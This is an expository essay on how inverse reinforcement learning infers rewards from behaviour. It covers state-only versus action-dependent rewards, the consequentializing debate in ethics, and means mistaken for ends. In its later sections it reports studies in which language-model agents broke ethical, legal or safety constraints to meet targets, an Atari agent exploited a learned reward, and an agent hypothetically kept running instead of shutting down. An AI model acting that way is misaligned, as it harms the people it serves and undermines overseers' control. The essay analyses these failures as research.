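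Another test is to ask people about a way of harming someone that they have never encountered. A new act should have no cached value, except one borrowed from similar acts, so an immediate objection would suggest an intrinsic dislike of harming people. Beckon is a natural example, since beckoning normally has pleasant results, and 58% of Railton's students rejected it. However, "harming a person" may have a cached value of its own. Nearly everyone's experience of harming others is bad, so there may be no one whose history would let an experimenter distinguish that value from an intrinsic dislike of harm. A cleaner experiment would use an act with no prior meaning, such as pressing a coloured button. Experimenters could give different groups different histories with it, remove all the consequences, and measure how much of the preference remains and for how long.

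### Judging and choosing

Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from choices, but most of the evidence on means and ends consists of judgements. Awad and colleagues asked what "the man in blue" should do. Miller and colleagues mostly asked how wrong it would be for someone else to act. In their second experiment, people judged their own hypothetical actions but did not have to carry them out.

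Such answers are judgements about what a bystander should do, and people may not act as they judge. Someone may approve of pushing but be unable to do it, or condemn it and do it in a panic. If the percentages that Awad and colleagues report are treated as the choices of a soft-optimal chooser, the drop from 81% in Switch to 51% in Footbridge amounts to a penalty of about 1.4 for acting in Footbridge rather than Switch. That penalty describes people's judgements, and it would predict their own behaviour only if the two match.

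People can also have an aversion that their choices don't show. The people who fired fake guns at an experimenter did as they were asked. An observer who saw only a record of their actions could easily conclude that they didn't mind, but measurements of their bodies showed that they did. To see the aversion in their choices, the experimenters would have had to offer an alternative, such as letting them pay a small sum to skip the shot.

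The opposite happens with the survivor of the café robbery, whose choices show a strong aversion to cafés but whose judgements show no objection to them. A reward function fitted to choices gives an action a low number whether the person thinks it is wrong or just can't face it. An observer needs that number to predict where the survivor will have coffee, but will learn more about what the survivor would object to in others by asking.

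One weakness of judgements is that they depend on whose position people imagine themselves in. Railton asked students whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall and kill its rider to save five pedestrians, and 38% said yes. At the next class they learned that most of them had pictured themselves inside the car. When Railton asked again, 57% said yes, and a week later 63% did.

Opinions about Footbridge also change, but more slowly. By the end of the term in one recent class, 56% of the students said that one should push the man. They had spent the term discussing the case but had no new experience of pushing people, so the model-free formula would have left their cached value for pushing unchanged.

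## Whether the means can be written into the outcome

Defenders of state-only rewards can respond to the evidence that people care about means by including the means in the state. In the medicine example, they would replace "has medicine" with two states, "has medicine, bought" and "has medicine, stolen", and give the second a lower reward.

1. Whatever a person minds about how they got a result is a fact about what happened.
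2. A state description can include any fact about what has happened so far.
3. A state-only reward can give different numbers to any two states with different descriptions.
4. So some state-only reward can represent any concern with means, and an observer who assumes a state-only reward loses nothing.

Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about what follows from accepting the first premise. The second is true for anyone free to design the states, as in the earlier example with the auxiliary states "has just paid" and "has just taken". The third is true by definition. The last step makes two claims, and its second claim doesn't follow from its first, because a description that can represent every motive may not help us find out which motive a person has.

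### Two meanings of "outcome"

In his 1997 essay *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished the *culmination outcome*, the end result alone, from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes the process that led to it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party notices the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if the host led them to it, but won't rush over and take it. The culmination outcome is the same either way, with the guest in the best chair. Sen calls this *chooser dependence*, because the value of the result depends on who chose it.

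An observer who records only where people sit could mistake this guest, who leaves the best chair to others, for someone who prefers a hard chair. A state-only reward on seats can fit the guest's choice perfectly, but it then wrongly predicts that the guest will be disappointed when the host offers the comfortable chair.

Sen's other kind of case is *menu dependence*, where the value of an option depends on what else is on offer. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, retell his example of a dinner guest who thinks it greedy to take the biggest piece of cake. If there are large, medium and small pieces, the guest may take the medium one. If the large piece is gone, the medium one is now the biggest and the guest should take the small one. No single ranking of the pieces reproduces this rule, because it would have to place medium at least as high as small in the first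 case but below small in the second.

The same guest would fail the existence test for state-only rewards. Suppose they take the small piece nine times as often as the medium one when those are the only two, but take the medium piece three times as often as the small one when the large piece is there too. If the next state records only which piece the guest ate, then 0.9[v(small) − v(medium)] must equal both ln 9 and −ln 3, which is impossible. A state-action reward can represent these choices because the present state includes the pieces on offer. A state-only reward can represent them only if the state after the meal also records what else was on the plate.

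Sen's distinction also affects how to classify his own work, which judges how well off people are partly by what they are free to do and be. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the person who fasts could choose to eat. The economist Kotaro Suzumura called this approach a form of consequentialism in 2000 and non-consequentialist in 2021. Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, traces such disagreements to the word "outcome". If a view is consequentialist when it considers only information about outcomes, whether Sen's approach qualifies may depend on whether "outcomes" means comprehensive or culmination outcomes.

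### Restating duties as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers have had the same argument about duties. According to act-consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. This seems to conflict with ordinary duties, such as the duty to keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. *Consequentialising* is a way of removing the conflict by treating whatever a rival theory considers relevant to whether an act is right as relevant to how good the outcome is (Portmore 2007, *Consequentializing moral theories*). If the rival theory forbids breaking promises, then "a promise has been broken" becomes a bad feature of the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentializing*, it is now standard for the outcome to include the act itself and everything else that would be the case if the person performed it.

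Adding broken promises to the list of bad things isn't enough, however. Most people think that Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking one each. If broken promises are equally bad whoever breaks them, two are worse than one and Abe should break his. Consequentialisers usually reply that the ranking can differ from person to person, so Abe may rank his own broken promise below two of other people's. Inverse reinforcement learning already allows this, because a reward function describes a single agent.

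A harder case is a person who won't lie now even to avoid telling more lies later. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, notes that the ranking must then count a lie now as many times worse than the same person's future lies. A fixed penalty on lying does not do this, even in a state-action reward. With a penalty of 1 per lie and a discount factor of 0.9, one lie now reduces the total reward by 1, while a lie at each of the next two steps reduces it by 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The agent therefore lies now to avoid lying twice later. The fixed penalty describes someone who wants to minimise their lies rather than someone who refuses to lie. Moving the reward from states to actions leaves part of the philosophers' problem unsolved, because the agent still maximises a total. Schroeder notes that an absolute ban on lying would require an infinite penalty.

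Portmore holds that the recipe works for any plausible theory. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that it doesn't work for every theory if everyone must share one ranking of outcomes. Such a ranking exists if and only if the theory meets three conditions. Everyone who faces the same options must have the same duties, every situation must offer at least one permissible option, and if one option is right and another wrong in some situation, the wrong one must never be right when both are available. The rule about cake violates the last condition, and so does a rule that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the options have well-being of 80, 100 and 120, the 80 option is wrong and the 100 option is right. If the 120 option is replaced by one with 60, the 80 option becomes right although the 100 option is still available.

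Brown thinks these limits are good news for consequentialism. If the recipe worked for every theory, "an act is right if and only if it maximises the good" would have no more content than "an act is right if and only if it is right". The first claim is worth making only because some verdicts would contradict it. Similarly, an observer learns something when a person passes the existence test for state-only rewards, because the person could have failed it.

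One can escape the limits by describing the options in more detail. For example, "the medium piece when a bigger one was there" and "the medium piece when it was the biggest" can have different places in a ranking. Dietrich and List object that if the description of each option includes its whole context, no option ever occurs in two contexts, so a trivial ranking fits any set of verdicts.

The philosopher Jamie Dreier answers this charge of triviality by accepting that the difference between the two kinds of theory is trivial. He argued in 2011 that if two theories agree about every possible act, they are the same theory in different notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If one person thinks that equality makes an act right, another thinks that it makes the outcome good, and both give it the same weight in every decision, it is hard to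 see what they disagree about. Dreier adds that we have no firm idea of a good outcome apart from our idea of what to choose, so we have no separate standard by which calling such an outcome "good" could be a mistake.

Schroeder replies that a moral theory should also explain why acts are right. A Kantian may approve of an act because it respects people, while a consequentialist approves of the same act because it does the most good. The order of explanation can also be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, who thought that broken promises are bad, if they are bad at all, only because breaking a promise is wrong. If so, a ranking that starts from the badness has the explanation backwards, although Portmore thinks the critics have it backwards. Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that consequentialism is appealing because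 it judges acts by their results, which leaves no room for a difference between killing and letting die. A consequentialist who avoids a counterexample by ranking killing as the worse outcome therefore gives up what made the view appealing.

Dreier's argument is good but limited when the aim is to predict behaviour. Two reward functions that give the same choices in every possible environment make the same predictions, so a psychologist would need other evidence to prefer one. But an observer sees a person's choices in only one pharmacy, or a few, and those choices can't establish that two accounts agree everywhere.

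### What finer states do to the evidence

Return to the person who pays 81% of the time, takes 9% of the time and waits 10% of the time, and split M into two permanent states, B for "has medicine, bought" and T for "has medicine, taken". Paying now leads to B and taking leads to T, so the two actions no longer have the same effects. The existence test becomes

- ln 9 = 0.9[v(B) − v(T)], which makes B worth 2.44 more than T
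- ln 8.1 = 0.9[v(B) − v(N)], which makes B worth 2.32 more than N.

Both equations have a solution, so a state-only reward fits. If needing medicine has a reward of 0, the reward is about 2.54 per step with bought medicine and 2.29 per step with stolen medicine. This reward represents the person's preference for paying as a slight but permanent dislike of living with stolen medicine.

However, a state-only reward would have fitted any three frequencies above zero, because there are two equations and two unknown differences in reward. Someone who stole 81% of the time and paid 9% of the time would be modelled as preferring stolen medicine to bought medicine. When stealing and paying both led to M, the same test rejected every state-only reward.

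State-action rewards lose something too. With a single M, all of them agreed that the reward for paying was 2.20 higher than the reward for taking. With B and T, the rule for two actions in the same state gives

r(N,pay) − r(N,take) = 2.20 − 0.9[v(B) − v(T)],

and the behaviour doesn't determine the last term.

| v(B) − v(T) | Reward for paying minus reward for taking | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
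| 0 | 2.20 | Minds stealing, but not having stolen |
| 2.44 | 0 | Minds having stolen medicine, but not the theft |
| 5 | −2.30 | Would enjoy the theft, but hates living with the result |

By using one state for having medicine, the observer therefore assumed that once the person has it, its origin makes no difference to them. If that is true, the earlier figure of 2.20 measures only the strength of the person's preference between the acts; otherwise it also includes regret, fear, or whatever else comes with owning stolen goods.

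These are three different people, and new evidence could distinguish them. Suppose the pharmacy lets people who stole medicine come back and pay, which moves them from T to B. The person in the top row gains nothing from B, so they have no reason to go back unless they like paying. The person in the middle row would give up something to put things right. So splitting M is a claim about what someone cares about, and it can be wrong.

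Adding states that record actions is a harmless change of notation only if neither the new state nor its action could occur without the other, as with the auxiliary state "has just taken". Rewarding that state is the same as rewarding the act of taking, so Dreier's view seems right about this case.

Finer states can still give testable predictions if choices made in different situations lead to the same states. Suppose the person sometimes gets medicine at a supermarket, and the records use B and T for both shops. A state-only reward then predicts the same ratio of paying to taking in both places. If the person pays nine times as often as they take at the pharmacy but only twice as often at the supermarket, no state-only reward fits both ratios, because 0.9[v(B) − v(T)] would have to equal both ln 9 and ln 2.

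A defender of state-based rewards could split T again, into "stolen from a pharmacy" and "stolen from a supermarket", and do the same after every later failure. Once every act in every place has its own state, the reward is just a numerical record of what the person did. It fits the choices in both shops but predicts nothing about a third. Because such a reward could fit any behaviour, it explains none. The same is true of a state-action reward with a separate number for every act in every place. Either kind of reward can explain behaviour only if we decide which situations to treat as alike before looking at the choices.

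### A robot that has to remember consent

That decision is especially hard when the relevant fact lies in the past. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tests this case with a simulated robot that looks after a sick person. The robot should give care if and only if the person wants it, but the person only occasionally says whether they do. At each step there is a 10% chance that they give consent and a 10% chance that they withdraw it. Between these signals, the robot has to rely on the last one.

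The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the person is giving consent now, and whether they are withdrawing it now. The person never gives and withdraws consent at the same time, so there are six states. The robot has two actions, caring and not caring.

A program that followed the rule supplied 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. Kasenberg and colleagues used standard inverse reinforcement learning software to fit a reward with one weight for each state, then ran the resulting policy for another 30 runs of 30 steps. They ran 500 trials of this procedure. In every trial, the learned policy did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

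They attribute the failure to the robot's lack of memory. The best policy for a reward on states, actions or transitions depends only on the current state, and when the person is silent, that state does not include the last signal. This limit is real, and it also prevents a reward from depending on a promise that the state leaves out.

It doesn't fully explain this result, though, because one of the three recorded facts can serve as a memory. A robot that has obeyed so far can check whether it gave care at the previous step. If it obeys any signal it receives and otherwise repeats its last action, it follows the rule perfectly from the first signal onward. This policy depends only on the six states, and a state-action reward can produce it by giving 1 for obeying a signal and 1 for repeating the last action when there is no signal.

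A state-only reward can't give the robot a reason to care in some of the six states and not in others. From every state, caring leads to a state in which the robot has just given care, and not caring leads to one in which it hasn't. The next signal is random and doesn't depend on the present state. The difference in value between caring and not caring is therefore the same in all six states under any state-only reward. A robot that always cares, or never does, is wrong about half the time on average, which is consistent with the errors that Kasenberg and colleagues found. Their learner had one weight per state and none for actions, so the form of the reward was enough to make it fail.

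Adding the person's current wishes to the state would also solve the problem, because a state-only reward would then be sufficient. Suppose the reward is 1 when the care just given matches what the person currently wants, and 0 otherwise. There is a 10% chance that the person will have changed their mind by the next step, so a robot that acts on their present wishes earns 0.9 on average at that step, and a robot that acts against them earns 0.1.

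The two solutions differ in how well they handle interruptions. If the robot has to stop for one step to recharge while consent is in force, the robot that repeats its last action will withhold care until the person next gives consent, which takes ten steps on average. The robot that remembers the person's wishes will resume care at once. The demonstrations contain no interruptions, so they fit a robot that keeps to its routine just as well as they fit one that respects consent.

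### Who decides what to remember

Kasenberg and colleagues expected critics to suggest adding consent to the state, and they agree that this would work in their example. They reply that someone would have to know that consent matters before the learning starts, and they consider three ways to avoid this requirement.

In a narrow setting, designers could perhaps foresee every relevant fact about the past. But Kasenberg and colleagues argue that knowing which parts of the past matter to an unknown norm is almost the same as knowing the norm, which would make the learning unnecessary. This is somewhat overstated, because a designer could list ten yes-or-no facts that often matter, such as whether someone has consented, promised or paid, and leave the learner to find out which of them affect the behaviour. Even this list multiplies the number of states by 1,024, though, and the learner would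 still miss any relevant fact left off it.

The state might instead include the entire history. No state would then occur twice in the same run, and the number of states would grow without limit. In the consent task, each step has three possible signals (consent, withdrawal or none) and two possible actions, which makes about 2 × 10²³ possible histories of 30 steps. The demonstrations contain only 900 steps. An observer who has seen a state only once can't estimate how often someone chooses an action in it, so counting choices no longer works.

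The remaining possibility is for the learner to work out what to remember while it learns what the demonstrator values. Kasenberg and colleagues say that their method, *norm inference*, does this. It looks for a rule instead of a reward, and writes the rule in a logic with terms for "at the next step", "always", "eventually" and "until". Under the consent rule, roughly, once the person consents, the robot must give care until they withdraw consent, and after a withdrawal it must not give care until they consent again.

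For each candidate rule, a program builds a small automaton that tracks as much of the past as the rule requires, which for the consent rule is essentially the last signal. The learner combines the automaton's states with those of the environment, so that the rule depends only on the current combined state. It then measures how badly the demonstrator breaks the rule by the smallest number of steps, discounted over time, that one would have to delete from the record for the rest to comply. The rule's score is this discounted count minus the count for an agent that acts at random, and a lower score is better. The method also favours short rules, and searches for rules by repeatedly varying and recombining candidates.

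Subtracting the cost of random behaviour prevents a rule from scoring well just because it fits all behaviour. A rule that nobody could break has zero cost for both the demonstrator and the random agent, so its score is zero. A rule scores well only if the demonstrator follows it and a random agent would often break it.

Kasenberg and colleagues did not report running norm inference on the consent task. They say it could find the rule in principle, because the demonstrator was following one that the logic can express, but the search would take a long time in practice. They did test it on a demonstrator that followed no rule and was maximising random rewards on a grid of 16 cells. In many of the 50 trials, a learner that followed the inferred rules earned almost as much as the demonstrator. This result is encouraging for imitation, but it doesn't show that the method can recover a rule that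 depends on the past.

They mention two other ways to learn a memory. A recurrent neural network could store the relevant parts of the past in its internal state while another part of the system learns the reward, but it would be hard to check what the network had stored. In 2017, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proposed a faster search for rules, but it requires rules that can be checked within a fixed number of steps. The consent rule can't be, because a person may withdraw consent after any length of time.

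Norm inference also depends partly on the designer's judgement. The learner can learn to keep track of the last consent signal only because someone has already specified which events count as giving and withdrawing consent. If the record contained only the person's raw speech, the learner would first have to work out that "not now, thanks" is a withdrawal. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but reply that inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from a list of features too.

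## What a learner gets wrong when it assumes the wrong form

A learning program has to assume some form for the reward before it processes any behaviour. If it assumes that reward depends only on states, it may miss that the person also cares about how an outcome is reached. If it lets reward depend on actions, it may instead assign value to an action that the person took only for its later result.

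### Watching someone who cares about means

The person who pays nine times as often as they steal is a simple example of the first error. As before, the best-fitting state-only reward gives about 2.5 per step with medicine and predicts 45% paying, 45% stealing and 10% waiting. This matches how often the person ends up with medicine, so an engineer who checked only that would miss the error.

Suppose the engineer gives this reward to a robot that fetches the person's medicine and always chooses the action with the highest value. In the original pharmacy, the robot is indifferent between paying and stealing. If the card reader fails one time in 20 but stealing always works, stealing has a value of 22.5 and paying about 22.4, so the robot always steals. An agent maximising the person's real reward would keep paying unless having the medicine were worth about 49 more to them than needing it,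 because only then would the risk of failure outweigh the gap of 2.20 between paying and stealing.

The wrong form can also distort what the learner concludes about outcomes. Suppose that stealing fails one time in five and the person behaves exactly as before. A state-only reward can now favour paying, because paying is more reliable. The best-fitting reward for each step with medicine rises from about 2.5 to about 3.4, and it predicts that the person will steal 36% of the time and wait less than 5% of the time. With a state-only reward, the learner can explain the person's reluctance to steal only by inferring that they are very anxious not to miss the medicine.

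Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar displacement in a post on inverse reinforcement learning with a mistaken model of the person. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A learner that assumes she plans rationally, apart from some noise, is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

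They also warn that an observer may be wrong about which actions a person can take. If a pharmacy keeps its medicine behind locked glass and the observer doesn't know this, a customer who never steals will seem strongly averse to stealing. A state-action reward would include that apparent aversion, so using this richer form of reward creates a risk of inferring a preference the customer may not have.

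Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes about how people choose are harmless. They consider a learner that assumes a person chooses noisily now but plans as if their later choices will be optimal. If the aim is only to find the best policy, the learner can be wrong about exactly how often the person takes each action, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the noise scale. A learner with the wrong transition probabilities is not guaranteed to achieve either aim.

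These guarantees apply only if the learner never observes behaviour that its model rules out. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens otherwise, because it depends on the algorithm. They show that the guarantees still hold when the analyst considers a narrower set of rewards, such as state-only rewards, provided the person's real reward belongs to that set. The pharmacy example fails both conditions, because no state-only reward fits the person's choices.

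Cao and colleagues suggest a less strict way of favouring outcomes over actions. When the equations for a state-only reward have no solution, the observer can find the value function that comes closest to solving them in the least-squares sense and calculate the corresponding state-action reward. This reward still reproduces the behaviour exactly and, in some sense, depends on actions as little as possible.

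Each equation compares one action with a reference action, and in the medicine example the answer depends on which reference the observer picks. The table sets the reward for waiting to 0.

| Reference action | Medicine, per step | Pay | Take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | 2.54 | 0 | −2.20 |
| Taking | 2.29 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Waiting | 2.41 | 1.10 | −1.10 |

The top row describes someone who dislikes stealing, the middle row someone who enjoys paying, and the bottom row someone who does a bit of both. Least squares can't distinguish between them. But a robot with any of these rewards would keep paying when the card reader was unreliable, so the method avoids the worst consequence of the state-only fit.

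Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, is by far the most used ethical theory in proposals for agents that reason about human values. They also take this approach. Their method starts from a list of values, learns a separate reward for each, and then learns how much weight each person gives to each value. They mention one contrasting approach, which learns duties from the ethical features of actions.

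Training on outcomes alone has a similar weakness, although designers supply the reward instead of inferring it from people. *RLVP* (2026) describes language-model agents whose tasks come with rules that don't affect the final result, such as reading something before changing it, or not repeating a request that has just been refused. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke such rules in nearly every episode. When the training also penalised each breach, the agents solved the tasks and followed the rules, using about as many actions as before. The comparison is based on three training runs, and the method needs rules that a program can check.

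*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 language models in 40 simulated work scenarios with strong performance targets. Individual models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints to meet the targets at rates from zero to 62.8%. The pressure came from the scenarios, so the results give little evidence about what the models' training rewards contributed.

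### Mistaking a means for an end

The second error can be much harder to notice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that understands the goal could be right every time, but a small mistake about how the task leads to the goal might lower its accuracy below 99%, and the worse explanation would then predict the behaviour better.

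Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study how much damage such a mistake can do. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over the long run, without discounting. The value of a state, V*(s), is then the total amount by which the rewards from that state onward exceed the long-run average, if the agent follows the best policy. A learned reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

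c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV*.

The constants c and k only rescale and shift the reward, while β measures how much the learner conflates the reward with the value function. At β = 1 the learner has learned the value function instead of the reward, and at lower values it has learned a mixture of the two.

The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε. There the reward is −1, and the agent can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M, and from there it returns to the common state.

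A repeat prescription fits this description. At home, the person asks for a prescription, which comes through on about one day in 15. They then spend a day queuing at the pharmacy, which they dislike, get the medicine the next day, and go home. The rewards and values below use ε = 1/15 and M = 20, as in Marklund and colleagues' illustrations, and the value of being at home is set to 0.

| State | Reward | Value |
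|---|---|---|
| At home | 0 | 0 |
| In the queue | −1 | 16.8 |
| Getting the medicine | 20 | 18.9 |

A full round takes 17 days on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per day. Never leaving home earns 0 per day, and standing in the queue forever earns −1 per day, the lowest possible average.

Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives 1.5 for being in the queue. An agent that completes the round earns 21.5 in 17 days, or about 1.26 per day. Staying in the queue earns 1.5 per day, so the agent stays there. The medicine is still worth far more than a day in the queue, but collecting it means going home and waiting about two weeks for the next prescription. Any reward above 1.25 for the queue has the same effect.

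Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 holds for any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough for that minimum, any policy that is best under the learned reward earns −1 per step under the true one. The proof shows that the learned reward for staying at the instrumental goal is higher than both the learned reward for staying in the common state and the average learned reward for a full round.

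How much conflation it takes to trap the agent depends on the problem. With the numbers in the table, the agent is trapped once β exceeds about 13%. This small weight is enough because the queue's value of 16.8 is so much larger than its reward of −1 that a 13% weight raises the learned reward there by about 2.3. In general, the agent is trapped when β is above roughly ε + 1/M. A conflation of 1% is therefore harmless in this pharmacy, but it would trap the agent if the medicine were worth 200 and a prescription came through on one day in 250.

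Potential shaping never creates such a trap, because it subtracts the potential of each state the agent leaves. Conflation rewards the agent for the value of the queue every day without that subtraction.

### How preference data produce the error

Marklund and colleagues then show how a common reward-learning method can produce complete conflation. The method learns from people's preferences between short records of behaviour and assumes, as before, that people count only the rewards within each record. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of a record's final state, so a record that ends in the queue looks good.

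Theorem 2 concerns comparisons between single steps from the same starting state, with unlimited data. Both steps include the starting state's reward, so it cancels. The person's preference then depends on V(x) − V(y), where x and y are the two states reached, while the learner models it as depending on r̂(x) − r̂(y). To match the person's answers, the learner must make these differences equal. If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, the learned reward r̂ equals the value function V plus a constant.

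Theorem 3 applies this reward to the three-state example and shows that, for every ε between 0 and 1, the agent earns −1 per step if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/15, this threshold is about 1.08. The trip to the pharmacy is worth making only if the medicine is worth more than 1, so almost any medicine worth queuing for leads to this result. With longer records, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone, and Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too.

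The learner fails because it has the wrong model of how people compare records. Restricting it to state rewards doesn't prevent the error, since all the rewards in these theorems are already on states. The environment doesn't cause the error either. An observer who watched the same person decide when to move and when to stay could recover their state-only reward up to a constant, provided the person chose soft-optimally with a known discount factor below 1. This is possible because only constant functions have the same expected next value under both actions in every state.

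Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems about misalignment only for the three-state example. They think two features make other environments vulnerable: states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and states with high value but low reward that it can. A clear example comes from a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. It stayed on the top rung instead, because the learned reward was high just before the key and the agent could collect that reward indefinitely.

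Their other cases are hypothetical. A program that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from therapists' transcripts to value short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion. It could then keep prompting short periods without building up to the longer ones that would cure the patient, because a cured patient leaves and the reward stops. An agent whose real goal is to shut down may stay on if it also earns reward for steps towards shutting down, because it can then repeat those steps. Marklund and colleagues admit that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

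### When the learner finds an advantage instead

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, start from a similar mismatch but reach a milder conclusion. They suppose that people prefer the record with less *regret*, the one that falls less short of the best possible behaviour. A record's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages. A learner that assumes people prefer the record with the higher total reward will therefore learn the advantage and use it as a reward.

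An exact advantage does no harm in the original environment. In the queue, staying has an advantage of about −2.1 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so the agent moves on and gets the medicine.

The two papers' assumptions about human preferences differ less than these results suggest. When outcomes are certain, the regret of a record is the value of its first state minus both its total reward and the value of its last state. For two records with the same first state, regret therefore produces exactly the preferences that Marklund and colleagues assume. A state-only reward can fit comparisons of single steps only by copying the value function. A state-action reward can fit them with the advantage, although the learner also needs comparisons between different starting states to identify it. In this case, leaving actions out of the reward turns a fairly harmless mistake into a severe one.

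Learning the advantage approximately can still go badly. If the two records in every pair have the same length, the data don't determine whether a constant has been added to every reward, and this matters when a task can end. Suppose buying the medicine earns a reward of 9 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. The advantages are 0 for buying and −0.9 for waiting. If the learner happens to add 2 to both, buying earns 2 once, while waiting earns 1.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 11 if the agent waits forever, so the agent never buys the medicine.

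Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in 90 small grid environments, without discounting. They looked at *loops*, sequences of steps that start and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total under the learned reward, an agent can repeat it forever and has no reason to finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when continuing would be better. In 75 of 1,080 runs, using the learned advantage as a reward performed differently from choosing the action with the highest learned advantage. The loop totals predicted which would do better in 73 of those runs.

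Letting records continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero at each further step, partly solves the problem. This gives the learner a reference point for the constant, and in the experiments it brought the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, where it should be. Choosing the action with the highest learned advantage is simpler and avoids the problem altogether, but the agent then cannot adapt when actions have new effects.

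Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chat models. Developers commonly learn a score from people's comparisons of replies, then train the model to give high-scoring replies without counting what happens later in the conversation. If the score is a reward, this sets the discount factor to zero, for which they find no justification. If the score is an advantage, ignoring later turns is correct because the advantage already includes them. The code is the same under both interpretations. Knox and colleagues cite their earlier evidence that regret describes people's preferences better than summed rewards, but they don't claim that regret describes them in every case.

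### What the remedies cost

Asking people to choose between two actions with the same result is probably the easiest check. If 100 people, or one person on 100 occasions, choose paying over stealing 90 times when both are sure to work, the estimated gap in reward is 2.20 with a standard error of about 0.33, which is enough to reject a state-only reward. The same kind of question can show that a learner has mistaken a means for an end. We can ask someone who queues only for the medicine whether they would rather queue or stay at home if the medicine would arrive at the same time either way. With a reward of −1 for queuing and a noise scale of 1, they should choose the queue only 27% of the time.

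It is hard to make the results equal and to get people to believe that they are. A person who is told that a theft will have no consequences may still imagine the pharmacist's reaction. Some means also can't be separated from their ends. Exercise improves health partly through the effort itself, so asking people to consider the effort without the health benefit is asking about a situation they have never been in.

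In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that learners should model how a person's values depend on one another. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. A standard learner might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she wants it only to avoid flu. He proposes that an outcome's value to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person believes it makes to the chances of other things they value.

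Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 to Miriam, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. If she places no value on vaccination itself, being vaccinated is worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 to her. Once she learns that she is already immune, it is worth nothing. A learner that had recorded the 1.2 as a reward for being vaccinated would keep booking her appointments. A learner that represented the value of avoiding flu separately from her belief about the vaccine would stop, and it could also predict how she would value a flu treatment she has never had the chance to choose.

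Asking Miriam why she wants the vaccine, and then why she wants to avoid flu, would quickly reveal much of this structure. But de Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula, with no experiment, and people's explanations may not match their actual motives. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that quick intuitions drive moral judgements more than deliberate reasoning does. For example, someone might explain their refusal to steal by saying they would get caught, because that is the easiest reason to give. Stated reasons therefore seem more useful for suggesting which desires depend on others than for measuring how much each desire matters.

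Another remedy needs no new data. The learner can use a state-action reward with a penalty for dependence on actions, so that it explains behaviour by outcomes where it can. In the medicine example, suppose the learner maximises the log-likelihood minus ten times the squared difference in reward between paying and taking. If the choices keep the same proportions, the estimated difference is 0.16 after ten choices, 0.87 after 100 and 1.81 after 1,000, and it approaches 2.20 as the number of choices grows. The analyst has to choose the size of the penalty, and if it is too large, the learner will miss a real concern with means when data are scarce.

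The penalty also does not correct the second error, because it favours explanations in terms of states, and being in the queue is a state. Even in the original pharmacy, it leads the learner to use the medicine to explain as much as possible of the preference for paying over waiting. The learner would therefore misread someone who simply enjoys paying.

Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the rewards a learner considers can sometimes make other mistakes less harmful. For example, if the reward can't depend on the next state, redistribution over next states is impossible, so an error in the transition probabilities might matter less. A penalty could provide some of this benefit without excluding the true reward. Skalse and Abate leave the effects of particular restrictions to future work.

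Using varied environments takes the most effort, because someone has to find or create a setting where the means no longer leads to the end, such as a pharmacy that delivers to people at home but still has a queue. The earlier assumptions about the person's tastes and knowledge must also hold there. But the observer sees what people do instead of what they say. Someone who still joined the queue every week would show that they get something from it besides the medicine.
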